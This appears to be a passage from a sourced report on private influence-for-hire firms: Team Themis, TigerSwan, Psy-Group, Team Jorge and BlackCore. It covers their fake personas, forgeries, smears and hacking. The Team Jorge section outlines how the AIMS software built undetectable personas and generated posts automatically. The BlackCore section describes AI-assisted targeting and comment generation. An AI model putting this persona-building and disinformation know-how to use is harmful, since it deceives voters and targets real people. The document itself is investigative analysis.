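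HBGary Federal was on the government's list of vendors interested in the contract. The security firm HBGary had set it up to handle government work, according to *Spy Games Inside The Convoluted Plot To Bring Down WikiLeaks*, an Ars Technica article reposted by Packet Storm. HBGary Federal's chief executive, Aaron Barr, a former Navy cryptologist hired from the defence company Northrop Grumman, was under heavy pressure to bring in money. In early 2011 Barr announced that he had identified leaders of the hacker collective Anonymous. Members of Anonymous broke into the company's systems and published thousands of emails, and the uproar drew attention to the Air Force notice.

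The emails also showed that in November 2010 HBGary Federal had joined the data-analysis company Palantir and an intelligence contractor, Berico Technologies, in a consortium called Team Themis. The consortium pitched its services in a proposal to Hunton & Williams, a law firm that represented the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. An accompanying slide, reproduced in emptywheel's *Themis Applies JSOC Techniques to Citizens “Extorting” from Corporate Clients* (2011), described the targets as groups that seemed organised to extort concessions through "online slander campaigns".

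The proposal, Berico Technologies' *Corporate Information Reconnaissance Cell* (2010), openly borrowed a method from Joint Special Operations Command, which hunts terrorist leaders. The command's cycle has five steps: find a person, fix his location, finish him by capture or killing, exploit whatever he leaves behind by searching it, and analyse the results to choose the next target. Team Themis kept the cycle and renamed most of the steps. "Finish" became "deliver effects", which meant working out how best to influence or limit an opponent and then doing it. The firms offered to compile target folders on individuals, including their "pattern of life", and to create personas to draw out information.

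A month later a Berico analyst sent the lawyers more specific ideas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government contractors targeted Chamber of Commerce’s critics* (2011). One was to plant a false document in the hope that the Chamber's critics would publish it. Another was to create "two fake insider personas" within the activist groups and use them to discredit the groups. The team thought the project could be worth $2 million.

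The law firm also asked the same companies for a plan for another client, Bank of America, which feared that WikiLeaks would publish its internal data. In a set of slides titled *The WikiLeaks Threat*, Palantir Technologies, HBGary Federal, and Berico Technologies suggested submitting fake documents to WikiLeaks and then pointing out the error, feeding its internal feuds, and attacking its servers to find out who had sent it documents. They also proposed disrupting support from sympathisers such as the journalist Glenn Greenwald, on the theory that most professionals would put their careers first if pushed.

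The companies pitched these plans but, as far as anyone has shown, did not carry them out. Staff did compile short dossiers on a few activists, with photographs and references to their families. The Chamber said it had known nothing of the proposals and that nobody had paid the three companies on its behalf. Some emails quoted in ABA Journal's *E-Mails Suggest Law Firm Considered ‘Dirty-Tricks’ Plan to Discredit Chamber Critics* seem to contradict the first claim, since one refers to a demonstration that "sold the Chamber". But the senders were hoping for a contract, so their account of what the Chamber thought may not be reliable.

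Palantir and Berico confirmed that their employees' emails were genuine, cut ties with HBGary Federal and blamed it for the aggressive tactics, although a Berico analyst had sent the December plan. Barr resigned. Calls for an official inquiry did not lead to one, and Barr later became head of cybersecurity at another large federal contractor, according to POGO, an American watchdog group.

Team Themis drew heavily on the state but did not make a sale. Its proposal named the special operations command as the source of its method, and one of the staff it advertised had commanded several special operations outposts. It also offered Palantir's software, which the CIA and other agencies already used.

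The evidence is weaker for persona software. Global Energy Monitor describes a leaked document in which a member of Team Themis explained how automation could let one person run many personas. That resembles what the Air Force wanted, but there is no evidence that code or training passed from the government to HBGary Federal. The Air Force's notice was public, so any company could read it and try to build the software.

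### TigerSwan

James Reese, a retired Army colonel and former commander in the special operations unit Delta Force, founded TigerSwan during the Iraq war. The company worked for the US military and the State Department. In September 2016, guards' dogs attacked people protesting against the Dakota Access oil pipeline near the Standing Rock Sioux reservation in North Dakota. Energy Transfer, the pipeline's parent company, then hired TigerSwan to take charge of security.

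*Leaked Documents Reveal Counterterrorism Tactics Used at Standing Rock* (The Intercept, 2017) draws on more than 100 internal documents leaked by a TigerSwan contractor. The company's staff called the protest movement "an ideologically driven insurgency with a strong religious component" and expected its supporters to behave as jihadists do after a defeat. They watched the camps from the air and listened to radio traffic. Agents with false names befriended protesters and reported on them. In an October 2016 report, staff wrote that exploiting rifts between Native and non-Native protesters, and between peaceful and violent ones, was critical to the effort to "delegitimize" the movement.

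That last aim makes this an influence operation as well as a spying one. The leaked reports suggested that TigerSwan had made and spread social media content critical of the protests. The Intercept's *After Spying on Standing Rock, TigerSwan Shopped Anti-Protest “Counterinsurgency” to Other Oil Companies* (2023) covers over 50,000 pages released later, in which WhatsApp chats and emails confirmed that the company had used its surveillance to develop online propaganda.

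It is unknown whether the propaganda changed anyone's mind. In a memo, TigerSwan claimed that the 2017 leak had helped it, because wary protesters were posting less and could no longer recruit or raise money effectively. It planned "targeted information operations" to keep them suspicious of one another. But the company was explaining away an embarrassing leak, and it had a commercial reason to exaggerate the threat and its own success. Reese once urged staff to "start going after" an activist, Tawasi, so that they would have more to show the client. Tawasi had many followers online but was not a prominent leader.

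TigerSwan staff also drafted pitches to sell the approach to the oil company ConocoPhillips and to Dominion, which was building a gas pipeline on the east coast. In one presentation, the company offered undercover agents, counter-protesters and help with a "pipeline narrative", under the counterinsurgency maxim "Win the populace, and you win the fight". Neither ConocoPhillips nor Dominion would say whether it had hired TigerSwan, and by 2023 there was no public sign that TigerSwan had won major new fossil fuel contracts.

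TigerSwan meets all three parts of the test. The American military developed and used these counterinsurgency methods, veterans brought them into the company, and Energy Transfer paid for the work. The methods were mainly for gathering intelligence and less for online persuasion.

The main regulatory response came from North Dakota's Private Investigation and Security Board, which licenses guards and detectives. TigerSwan had told the board that it was doing "management and IT consulting" and no security work. The board refused it a licence in December 2016 and sued in June 2017 because the company had kept operating. A judge declined to ban TigerSwan from the state and later dismissed the suit, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal (Associated Press, 2019). The board also sought $2 million in an administrative case and eventually settled for $175,000.

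EnergyNow (2018) reported that Louisiana cited TigerSwan's problems in North Dakota when it refused the company a licence. The North Dakota board obtained TigerSwan's internal files through the litigation, and in 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they were public records. Energy Transfer had fought for nearly two years to keep them secret. The board's complaint was about unlicensed security and investigative work, so it would have had no such case if TigerSwan had held a licence or had only spread propaganda online.

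### Were these ordinary methods?

Berico's chief executive defended the Themis proposal as "consistent with industry standards for this type of work". In Pipeline & Gas Journal (2018), TigerSwan's lawyer argued that consulting and putting information in a report were not security work under state law.

This is partly true. Team Themis planned to start with background checks, LinkedIn and Facebook, which any private investigator could use. Even emptywheel, a blog that strongly criticised the proposal, called its special operations diagram a fancy graphic for the kind of analysis that civilians do all the time. Private detectives were infiltrating American labour organisations in the nineteenth century. Military language also helps to sell such services, so a firm's account of its methods may exaggerate how military they are.

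The defence that such work is standard public relations fails for the worst of the Themis ideas, such as forging documents and breaking into servers. Berico's chief executive himself called some of what he read in the emails "reprehensible".

At TigerSwan, the military language seems to have affected whom the staff watched. A conventional guard company protects equipment and looks out for trespassers. Slides for one undercover TigerSwan mission, published by The Intercept (2020), listed the independent press among the "belligerents" at Standing Rock. In another report, TigerSwan called for closer scrutiny of Palestinians in the camp while admitting it had no information to suggest terrorist tactics. The veterans on its staff were used to sorting a population into insurgents and their supporters, and they did the same with American citizens. The rule limiting military psychological operations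 to foreign audiences did not apply to TigerSwan's employees.

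## Psy-Group and Team Jorge

Psy-Group and Team Jorge were Israeli groups that sold influence operations to private clients and advertised their staff's experience in intelligence and the special forces. Psy-Group was a company with lawyers and a brochure, and it closed in 2018. Team Jorge, Tal Hanan's group, was more secretive, and undercover reporters exposed it in February 2023. Veterans of state service worked in both, but it is harder to show that either group sold methods they had learned there.

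### From watching jihadists to selling persuasion

Israel's army and intelligence services train large numbers of conscripts, many of whom later join private security and technology firms. One such firm, Terrogence, used fake personas to enter jihadist web forums and gather information. According to Adam Entous and Ronan Farrow's 2019 New Yorker article "Private Mossad for Hire", Terrogence's founder, Gadi Aviran, hired an army intelligence officer named Royi Burstien to develop the business. Burstien later founded Psy-Group, which belonged to the businessman Joel Zamel.

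An operator whose persona has won the trust of extremists can argue with them as well as listen. The same skill works on voters or a client's critics, so moving from monitoring to influence was probably a small step. Press reports also describe Burstien as a former commander of an Israeli psychological warfare unit. If they are right, he is one of the clearer cases of someone running psychological operations for a state and then selling similar work privately.

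### Psy-Group in American elections

In the spring of 2016 Rick Gates, a senior official in Donald Trump's campaign, asked Psy-Group for proposals. The New York Times obtained copies and reported on them in October 2018. The firm called the plan "Project Rome", according to The Week's *While working for the Trump campaign, Rick Gates sought plans*.

Benton Institute's *Rick Gates Sought Online Manipulation Plans From Israeli Intelligence Firm* summarises three proposals. The first would use fake personas to attack Trump's rival Ted Cruz and sway 5,000 Republican convention delegates. That number presumably included alternates, since fewer than 2,500 delegates could vote. The second offered research on Hillary Clinton and people close to her, along with "complementary intelligence activities". The third was a months-long plan to use social media to expose or widen divisions among rival campaigns.

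CNN's *Top Trump campaign official requested online manipulation plans from Israeli company* (2018) noted that there is no evidence the campaign acted on any of this, and that a person who knew of the discussions said Gates was ultimately not interested. The first proposal would not have been useful for long anyway, since Ynet's *Trump's aide sought help from Israeli spy firm* mentions a proposal document dated April 2016 and Cruz left the race on 3 May.

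Zamel met Donald Trump Jr. that August, according to The Washington Times (2018). The Times of Israel's *Ex-Mossad agents formed company that targeted Clinton campaign, BDS activists* reports that Psy-Group also claimed to have turned Bernie Sanders supporters against Clinton on Facebook. No published evidence supports that claim, and the firm had a reason to make it because it was trying to enter the American election market.

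American law forbids foreigners to contribute to or spend money on elections at any level, but a campaign can generally buy services from a foreign firm at the market price. The legality of work like Project Rome therefore depended on who paid and who made the decisions. Psy-Group hired the law firm Covington & Burling to review its work. Stuart Eizenstat, a partner there, declined to discuss the advice with The New York Times, so the public does not know which activities, if any, the lawyers approved.

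The best-documented sale was much smaller. Yorai Benzeevi ran the hospital in Tulare, a California town of 64,000 people, where residents were campaigning to remove him. He hired Psy-Group to create fake social media opposition to these residents, according to The Forward's *How An Israeli ‘Mossad For Hire’ Firm Manipulated A Small Town*. The immediate contest was a 2017 vote on whether to recall hospital board member Parmod Kumar.

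Entous and Farrow put the price at $230,000, about $3.60 per resident. Kumar lost. Fake personas may work poorly in a small town, where neighbours can ask one another who a new commenter is.

Psy-Group also targeted activists on American campuses who supported a boycott of Israel. The campaign's aim matched the Israeli government's, but The New Yorker reported that private American donors paid for it.

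The company went into liquidation in 2018, while special counsel Robert Mueller's investigators were looking into its work. Mueller charged nobody at the firm. Burstien continued the same kind of work at Percepto, a new company he ran with the political consultant Lior Chorev. In 2023, the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories reported that Percepto had offered undercover reporters "deep" personas, which operators build up over time until they pass for real people, such as journalists.

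### Four meetings with "Jorge"

The same consortium investigated Hanan. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes four meetings between July and December 2022, three online and one at the group's office in Modi'in, Israel. The undercover reporters were Gur Megiddo of TheMarker, Omer Benjakob of Haaretz and Frédéric Métézeau of Radio France.

According to *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail*, published by OCCRP, a partner in the investigation, undercover reporters posed as middlemen for a client with business interests in Chad who wanted to delay that October's election, perhaps indefinitely. They went through a series of intermediaries to reach "Jorge" and saw his face only when they visited the office. They recorded about six hours of video and bought nothing.

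Hanan told them that a presidential campaign normally cost €15 million, but that he would take at least €6 million for this one because only two months remained. In a brochure he sent to Cambridge Analytica in 2015, he had asked for $160,000, plus $40,000 for travel. Andrzejewski contrasts that price with the €6 million, but the $160,000 covered only an eight-week phase of research and preparation.

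### How AIMS builds and runs a persona

The group's persona-management software was called Advanced Impact Media Solutions, or AIMS. The Guardian, another partner in the investigation, described a demonstration in which Hanan chose a nationality and a sex, then matched a photograph to a name. The result was the persona of a British woman called Sophia Wilde, with an email address and a date of birth. AIMS used stolen photographs of real people.

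Platforms often require a phone number to keep out automated accounts. Team Jorge appears to have used a commercial website that receives confirmation texts on a customer's behalf, a service that typically costs 50 cents or less. AIMS then sent the persona's internet traffic through ordinary people's home connections, which made it harder for a platform to detect that one operator ran many accounts.

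Because an account with no history looks suspicious, AIMS personas left trite comments on celebrities' YouTube videos, and some had working Amazon and Bitcoin accounts. An operator could switch between personas in a single program. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hanan also advertised a "blogger machine" that created websites for the personas to quote.

By the end of 2022 the software could also write the posts. Hanan typed "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby" and asked for ten negative tweets, which appeared twelve seconds later. The English was clumsy, and one tweet referred to "President Brother Déby".

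Hanan's brother Zohar said one operator could run about 300 profiles, while the US Air Force had requested ten per user in 2010. AIMS hid its operators' location much as the Air Force's software was meant to, but nothing suggests that Hanan copied that software.

In Development and Cooperation's *Mercenaries of digital disinformation*, Alberto Escorcia, a Mexican researcher who took part in the investigation, compared AIMS to TweetDeck, an ordinary program for managing several Twitter accounts. He thought the group's methods were old and unsophisticated but effective, consisting mostly of huge amounts of spam that hired influencers then promoted.

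### Boasts and proof

Reporters checked some of what the group told them in its sales pitch.

| The group's claim | What reporters found |
|---|---|
| It had worked on 33 presidential campaigns, 27 of them successfully | Evidence that suggests meddling in at least two presidential elections |
| It controlled more than 30,000 profiles | About 1,700 Twitter accounts linked to 21 campaigns |
| It could enter officials' private accounts | Confirmation from people in Kenya and Mozambique |
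| It could place stories on French television | BFM TV had broadcast the item Hanan showed, but the client is unknown |
| It had attacked computer networks during Catalonia's 2014 vote | Spanish investigators had no evidence of this but thought it plausible |
| It had sold AIMS to the intelligence services of more than ten countries | No published confirmation |

The hacking evidence is the strongest. In late July 2022, Hanan opened the Telegram account of Dennis Itumbi, who ran digital strategy for the Kenyan presidential candidate William Ruto. Hanan used the account to send a businessman a message that read "11", then tried to delete it but removed only Itumbi's copy. The reporters contacted the businessman, who still had the message. Celso Correia, Mozambique's agriculture minister, confirmed that a Gmail account on Hanan's screen appeared to be his.

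Hanan claimed to do this through SS7, an old system telephone companies use to route calls and texts. Someone who can insert false commands into SS7 can divert a text message containing a login code, then sign in as the account's owner.

The reporters also confirmed that the fake accounts existed. They asked Hanan to spread a false rumour that Emmanuel, an emu famous on the internet, had died, then traced the accounts that used the hashtag #RIP_Emmanuel and found others that Team Jorge controlled. Some had attacked the UK Health Security Agency while it was investigating a laboratory over some 43,000 false negative Covid tests. Others had defended Tomás Zerón, a former Mexican official wanted over the investigation into the disappearance of 43 students.

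The reporters could not always identify the clients. The laboratory's owner said it had never heard of "Jorge", and Zerón's lawyer said Zerón was not responsible for any campaign on his behalf. The evidence that the accounts ran these campaigns is therefore much stronger than the evidence about who paid for them.

### Nigeria, 2015

Leaked emails show that the group worked with Cambridge Analytica on Nigerian president Goodluck Jonathan's re-election campaign. The two teams met in London, Davos and Abuja, according to a summary of the Guardian's reporting by the Nigerian news outlet ICIR.

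Former Cambridge Analytica employees told the Guardian in 2018 that Israeli hackers came to the office with USB drives that seemed to hold politicians' private emails. The hackers offered personal data about Muhammadu Buhari, Jonathan's opponent, and some staff panicked and wanted nothing to do with it. Cambridge Analytica's emails eventually connected the hackers to Hanan. In May 2015, Alexander Nix emailed to ask for the surname of "Jorge (from Israel black-ops co)", and Brittany Kaiser replied that Tal Hanan was the chief executive of Demoman International.

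It is less clear who knew about the work. OCCRP says Kaiser told British MPs that she had introduced Jonathan to the Israeli consultants, but the Guardian found no indication that he knew of either team's efforts. A wealthy Nigerian supporter reportedly paid for the work, which may explain why these accounts differ. Kaiser said that nobody had commissioned the consultants to do anything illegal.

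Team Jorge's side apparently lost both of the elections with the best evidence of its involvement. Jonathan became the first Nigerian president to lose at the ballot box, despite what The Conversation called "massive advantages of incumbency". In Kenya, Hanan had hacked aides of the candidate who won.

If 27 of 33 campaigns had succeeded, two picked at random would both be failures only about 3 per cent of the time. Reporters did not pick these two at random, and failed campaigns may be more likely to leak, but the record gives little support to the claimed success rate. A client's victory also would not show that Hanan had caused it.

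### Demoman and the law

Hanan told the reporters that what his group did was "intelligence work more than anything". But the biography on Demoman's website says he served in an elite bomb-disposal unit, which would have taught him little about persuasion. Mashi Meidan and Shuki Friedman, two associates who attended meetings with the reporters, fit his description better. Israeli security sources said both had worked for the domestic intelligence service, the Shin Bet. Meidan's lawyers said he left government service in 2006 and had never been associated with any entity called Team Jorge. State experience clearly passed into the group, but nobody has identified a particular influence method or piece of software that came with it.

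Demoman appeared on a register of defence companies on the Israeli defence ministry's website. Under a 2007 law, the ministry's Defense Export Control Agency regulates exports of defence equipment, know-how and services, and companies must register before they can get licences to market or export them. The listing shows that Demoman had registered, but not that officials had approved AIMS, knew about it or considered it a defence product. The Jerusalem Post therefore overstated the listing's meaning when it described the company as "endorsed" by the ministry.

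Hanan sold his hacking services outside Demoman. Andrzejewski points out that Israeli law forbids selling hacking services to private clients or for use in foreign political campaigns. Hanan denied "any wrongdoing" and did not answer detailed questions. Zohar Hanan said he had worked "according to the law" all his life.

No charge against Tal Hanan over this work has come to light. Soon after the exposure, The Jerusalem Post argued that it was unclear which law much of the group's conduct broke, since campaigns have always spread lies and former intelligence officers can do so without disclosing secrets. That may be true of the fake personas, but it is a poor defence of accessing a minister's email. The newspaper suggested that Israel could forbid former intelligence staff from doing certain kinds of work, but acknowledged that this would be difficult because officials might welcome a very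 similar campaign against Iran's government.

The consequences fell mostly on people outside Team Jorge and on the group's accounts. BFM TV dismissed Rachid M'Barki, who had presented the item Hanan showed, about sanctions hurting Monaco's yacht builders. M'Barki had told the channel he received no payment. French magistrates placed him under formal investigation in December 2023. Meta removed AIMS accounts from its platforms after reporters gave it a sample.

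Max Hoppenstedt, who covered the story for Der Spiegel, later said there were signs that Team Jorge might have gone back to work after a short break.

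## BlackCore

BlackCore offered much the same services as Team Jorge and came to public attention three years after reporters exposed that group. In May 2026 Reuters reported that French officials suspected BlackCore of smearing three candidates in that spring's municipal elections. The company had advertised itself to governments and political campaigns as "built for the modern era of information warfare". Its website and LinkedIn page disappeared after Reuters asked questions, according to The Jerusalem Post's version of the story.

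VIGINUM published its technical report on 11 June, and the Social Science Research Council's *VIGINUM Technical Report* gives a short English summary. The agency concluded that the campaign met the criteria for foreign digital interference: clearly false or misleading content, deliberate artificial amplification, a foreign actor and a threat to the nation's fundamental interests. None of these criteria requires investigators to name the client or the operator, so VIGINUM could be confident that interference had occurred but unsure who was responsible.

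### The campaign against three candidates

The campaign, which VIGINUM calls Rokh Solis, attacked La France Insoumise (France Unbowed, or LFI), a hard-left, pro-Palestinian party. It singled out three members of parliament who were running for mayor: Sébastien Delogu in Marseille, François Piquemal in Toulouse and David Guiraud in Roubaix. The operators set up four websites between 9 and 19 February 2026.

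The first, blogdesophie.com, posed as the blog of a former colleague who accused Delogu of rape. A video showed a woman from behind, speaking in an altered voice. Leaflets with a QR code for the site appeared on walls in Marseille, and VIGINUM identified five of the locations. In a written question to the interior minister, *Opération d'ingérence étrangère dans les élections municipales*, Delogu dated the start of the operation to 19 February, the day the blog's Facebook page appeared.

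A second site carried a forged letter in which Delogu offered to sell a calendar of photographs of himself, some nude, to raise money for Gaza. On a related Facebook page, the operators misspelled his name as "Delgou" in the contact details.

The operators accused Piquemal of paedophilia, violence and support for Hamas's terrorist acts. They also created a Facebook page impersonating Enfance et Partage, a real child-protection charity. For a week they only copied the charity's posts. Then they posted that Piquemal was under investigation for assaulting a minor while he was a teacher. Nobody reacted to these posts. Two Facebook pages attacked Guiraud, mostly over his pro-Palestinian positions.

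The fourth site, lalternative2026.com, was subtler. The operators presented it as a citizens' initiative to help Muslims choose a candidate. It listed 108 left-wing candidates, mostly from LFI, next to demands such as a religious legal system, implying that LFI supported them.

The operators then invented a supporter and an opponent for this fake initiative. The supporter took the name of Forsane Alizza, a small radical Islamist group that was active from 2010 to 2012. The opponent, "Renaissance Catholique Nationale", posed as a Catholic nationalist movement and warned its TikTok followers about the site. VIGINUM thinks the quarrel was probably meant to draw attention to both sides and polarise debate about Muslims in France.

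Parts of the operation began before the election campaign. In October 2025, politicians and staff of the far-right National Rally received WhatsApp messages signed "Forsane Alizza" from a British number. The Catholic movement's TikTok account had spent months posting English-language videos about terrorist attacks in Europe, and one of its audio files was still named "Ireland Real News". The account had 112,500 followers, but some presumably followed it for the earlier videos.

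### Followers, comments and votes

Much of the visible support was artificial. On 5 March "Sophie" had 416 followers on X, and 403 of those accounts had been created the day before. Three days later only 13 followers were left, probably because X had suspended the rest. It is unclear whether the operators bought these followers or created the accounts themselves, although VIGINUM thinks they probably bought one of the Facebook pages they renamed "Forsane Alizza".

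The timing of their posts exposed the fake accounts on Facebook. Nine comments appeared under one video at exactly 12:40 on 21 February. Shortly after midnight on 6 March, at least 21 accounts posted the same link to piquemalzero.com on Piquemal's official page within about a minute.

A separate set of 39 accounts, many with common French names and AI-generated photographs, shared the attacks in Facebook groups. Most had joined French political groups the previous September. On 23 February some joined groups for Arabs in Toulouse and Muslims in Marseille, so the operators seem to have wanted to reach voters LFI was courting.

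The campaign gained little visibility. VIGINUM found only five social media shares of lalternative2026.com, even though the operators had paid a press-release service to place an article about it on several sites, including the Associated Press's. Most of the personas disappeared soon after Le Monde exposed part of the operation on 9 March.

Guiraud won in Roubaix. Delogu withdrew from the second round to avoid splitting the left-wing vote, and Piquemal narrowly lost. A member of Piquemal's camp told Euronews (2026) that they were "certain" hostile advertisements had affected the second round, because these had circulated online for about four hours after the legal end of campaigning. She said thousands of people could have seen them. Piquemal said some ran in the local newspaper La Dépêche du Midi, which announced legal action against whoever was behind them.

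VIGINUM found that the websites and social media accounts had low visibility, but this does not establish what effect the advertisements had. The campaign bases its argument on how many people might have seen the advertisements, but nobody has published evidence that they changed votes, and a narrow defeat has many possible causes.

### From the websites to the company

The four websites used Cloudflare, which hides a site's real internet address. VIGINUM got around this with a "pingback", a WordPress feature that can make a site's server reply directly and so reveal its address. Because the sites shared an address and images on three of them listed the same author, VIGINUM has high confidence that they belonged together.

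Several clues pointed to Israel. Some image files on lalternative2026.com had Hebrew characters in their names, and online tools placed the Catholic TikTok account in Israel. Two of the 39 Facebook accounts later took Israeli names and gave locations in or near Tel Aviv. Other fake accounts that followed "Sophie" on X normally reposted material from ELNET, a pro-Israel organisation, but anyone can do that without ELNET's involvement. Someone who wanted to blame Israel could also have planted the Hebrew characters in the file names.

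Some of the evidence for the connection to BlackCore involved Angola. The 48 Facebook accounts that amplified Angolan government posts also promoted the ruling party, the MPLA. The two renamed French accounts had liked some of their posts. One account named "Carlos Fernandes" had previously been named "Alex Dupuis", and some comments under Angolan government posts were in French, apparently by mistake. BlackCore's web domain included the address angola-plan.blackcore.online, which referred to training for the Angolan government.

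The other connection was through servers. A BlackCore address for client proposals shared a server with two other domains, electric-marinade.com and omrisystems.com, which hosted tools for artificial amplification. The mail server for electric-marinade.com handled only two other domains, one of which belonged to "Sadaqah Palestine", a sham Palestinian charity. Accounts that commented on the charity's X posts behaved like those that had commented on the French smear pages.

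This last step is weak because operators can buy fake accounts or hire comment services, so the same accounts, or similar ones, may serve unrelated customers. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, that somebody was probably storing for later use. Some accounts in the French operation had also joined Facebook groups for used cars in Kentucky and for keyboard players, which would be odd for personas made only to influence French voters.

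Better support came from a source independent of VIGINUM's server and domain-name evidence. An anonymous person gave Reuters documents in which BlackCore took credit for a 14-week social media operation for an African government. When Reuters asked Meta about that operation, Meta said the network behind it was tied to the French campaign. Meta can see how accounts log in and who administers pages, which outside investigators usually cannot. However, it did not name BlackCore.

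At least one company disputes part of the technical trail. It told Libération that the product in question was still in development and had never been used. It also said that it had never owned or used electric-marinade.com and had no connection with BlackCore.

In one heading of its report, VIGINUM calls an Israeli company "probably" the source of the campaigns, but in the summary it says only that BlackCore's strategies resemble those of Rokh Solis and that the operators' exact role is unclear. Neither VIGINUM nor Reuters could find BlackCore in Israel's company records, so it may not be a registered company, and a licensing rule would be hard to apply to an unregistered seller.

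### What the tools did

In a demonstration on its website, BlackCore claimed to have 1,600 fake personas across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It also offered to send private messages in bulk and to place personas inside online communities. *Фейки, боты и «правильные» комментарии. BlackCore превратила информационные операции в B2B-сервис* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the Citizen Lab found a larger claim of several thousand accounts. Nobody has verified either number.

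One of the tools on the linked domains searched for Facebook groups. A language model turned a user's request into search keywords, and the program used these to find the main groups on the subject. An operator could presumably describe an audience, such as Muslims in Marseille, and get a list of places to send personas. This replaces some of a junior analyst's work, but not the harder part of target audience analysis, which is working out what would change people's behaviour.

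Another program was called Avatar Data Generator. VIGINUM inferred from its name and login page that it probably managed personas. The US Air Force wanted similar software in 2010, but by 2026 image generators could supply the personas' faces.

Antipov describes an Israeli network from Meta's August report whose operators used AI to mass-produce comments tailored to the posts they answered. In a method they called "Mother-Child", supporting accounts created activity around a main post so that more people would see it. The Citizen Lab thinks this network was probably BlackCore's.

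Much of the French operation used ordinary commercial services, including WordPress, the design website Canva and Google's Gemini image generator. One of the operators apparently uploaded a screenshot of their desktop to "Sophie's" blog by mistake, showing the tools they used and a date in a format uncommon in France.

### Teaching a government in Angola

According to Antipov's summary of The Citizen Lab's note, BlackCore's course for Angolan government employees began on 19 January 2026 and ran for more than 14 weeks. It covered storytelling, copywriting, web traffic management and social media. Students launched real campaigns and reviewed the results. Zazoom's *Ecco come un’azienda israeliana di marketing insegna ai governi a disinformare* (2026) adds that the aims were to create positive stories about the government, develop fake profiles and spread content more widely.

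The main exercise used an invented news outlet on Facebook called Agita News. Personas shared its posts in Facebook groups, and a spreadsheet called "FB Activity" listed each post's date and link, the groups to share it in, and the personas involved. Citizen Lab researchers checked five of the persona names and confirmed with high confidence that two were fake.

The posts reached far more people than the French smears did. One Agita News post had nearly 200,000 views, and a few deceptive posts drew close to 50,000 reactions. But the reaction counts are unreliable because the method involves faking reactions, and the spreadsheet tracked only the operators' own activity.

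The Citizen Lab could not directly confirm that the course took place or identify its teachers and students. It considered the course very likely to have happened because an internal report matched real accounts and pages. The seller's documents can exaggerate its success, but they are less likely to describe real pages by accident.

It is also unclear who ordered the course. The documents Reuters saw describe an African government as a client, but BlackCore wrote them.

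If the account is right, the skills moved from a private firm to a state. Government employees who can set up personas and measure reach no longer need the firm, and they can use the skills on their own citizens. Angola has since passed a law, in force from 4 August 2026, against fake accounts, bots and coordinated campaigns. Maka Angola supports some of its provisions but fears the law lets the government decide what is true.

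### Scotland, New York and Togo

At the June press conference, VIGINUM's head, Marc-Antoine Brillant, said the same methods appeared to have been used in operations elsewhere (L'Orient Today, *Israeli firm BlackCore suspected of meddling in New York and Scotland votes*, 2026). The evidence for those operations is weaker than for the ones in France or Angola.

The most detailed figures are for Scotland. Between 6 January and 8 May 2026, at least 256 fake accounts posted about 1,400 comments in English, mostly under posts by First Minister John Swinney, his Scottish National Party (SNP) and the Scottish government. The party's head of digital said its pages had received an "unprecedented level" of negative reactions and comments during the May election. The accounts had also commented on the sham charity's posts, which is how VIGINUM connected them to BlackCore's servers. But they mostly promoted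 lifestyle and cryptocurrency posts. That looks like the work of a comment service with many customers, and BlackCore may have owned the service or been one of its customers.

Some of the fake French accounts joined New York neighbourhood groups in October 2025, a month before the mayoral election. Two reposted material from Andrew Cuomo, who lost to Zohran Mamdani. This shows that someone was using the accounts around the election, but reposts from two accounts would hardly count as a campaign.

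A phone number on the sham charity's website led to a TikTok account, located in Israel, that promoted an Israeli hospital in Togo. The customer who ordered the charity's logo from a freelancer also ordered AI videos that seemed to be for viewers in Togo or Gabon. VIGINUM noted that another website this customer had commissioned shared internet addresses with BlackCore's site, but the match means very little because these are standard addresses of the website builder Wix, which hosts huge numbers of unrelated sites.

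### No proven state origin

No published evidence shows that BlackCore's staff or methods came from a military or intelligence unit. Nobody has publicly confirmed who ran it, so there are no service records to check. The phrase "information warfare" comes from BlackCore's own advertising.

The closest thing to a state connection is indirect. The login page for Avatar Data Generator showed the name of another company, Galacticos AI, which appears among the start-ups supported by Cygun, a firm run by Yigal Unna. Unna was the first director general of Israel's National Cyber Directorate and had worked for the Shin Bet and for Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit. VIGINUM considers him a central figure in the network of Israeli cyber companies around BlackCore.

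This does not show that Unna worked for BlackCore, knew about its campaigns or passed on any methods. His known background is in cyber security and intelligence, and investors often support start-ups without knowing every use of their software. BlackCore therefore meets only the private-sale part of the test for migration. The evidence of a private sale is good for Angola but incomplete for France, where VIGINUM could not identify the client and Brillant allowed that there may not have been one.

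### What officials and courts did

Interior Minister Laurent Nuñez told the Assemblée nationale that the government had created a network to protect elections by detecting foreign interference operations and informing voters and parties. The network identified four operations against the municipal elections. A VIGINUM official told IRIS that known pro-Russian groups were behind two of them.

Cérez (2026), in *L’État renâclerait à faire la lumière sur les ingérences israéliennes*, relayed a claim by the weekly Le Canard enchaîné that the courts and the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, lacked enthusiasm for the search for the client. The same day, Nuñez called the matter "extremely grave" and promised to publish the full report, according to Statement's *France Opens Inquiry into Election Interference* (2026). VIGINUM's report came out three weeks later.

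Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu then said France had asked Israel to explain BlackCore's actions and help find whoever had hired it. In May, Israel's Foreign Ministry had told Reuters it was not aware of BlackCore. The Israeli embassy in Paris now said it was waiting for details from France so that Israel could investigate, and denied any intention to interfere in French politics.

Platforms acted faster than courts. By mid-May Meta had removed the network of accounts and pages, and TikTok had removed an account that promoted one of the fake sites. Delogu had filed a defamation complaint in March over "Sophie's" blog and the QR codes. Piquemal had gone to the police and asked the Toulouse Administrative Court to annul the election. In May the court had not ruled, and the Toulouse prosecutor said Piquemal's complaints were too recent to have produced any leads.

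## Troll farms for hire in Russia and the Philippines

In Russia and the Philippines, many of the people who ran fake political personas came from advertising, public relations or journalism, and some later went to work for the state. BlackCore may therefore not be unusual in having no known military past. Some firms do fit the history given by EUvsDisinfo, which traces influence-for-hire back to governments, from Soviet disinformation to Russia's troll farms (organisations that pay staff to post under fake personas).

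### The Internet Research Agency

Yevgeny Prigozhin, a caterer who also founded the Wagner mercenary group, owned the best-known troll farm, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg. He first admitted this in February 2023, telling Der Spiegel, "I invented it, I created it, I ran it for a long time" (The Moscow Times, *Wagner Founder Prigozhin Admits He Was Behind Russia's Infamous Troll Farms*, 2023).

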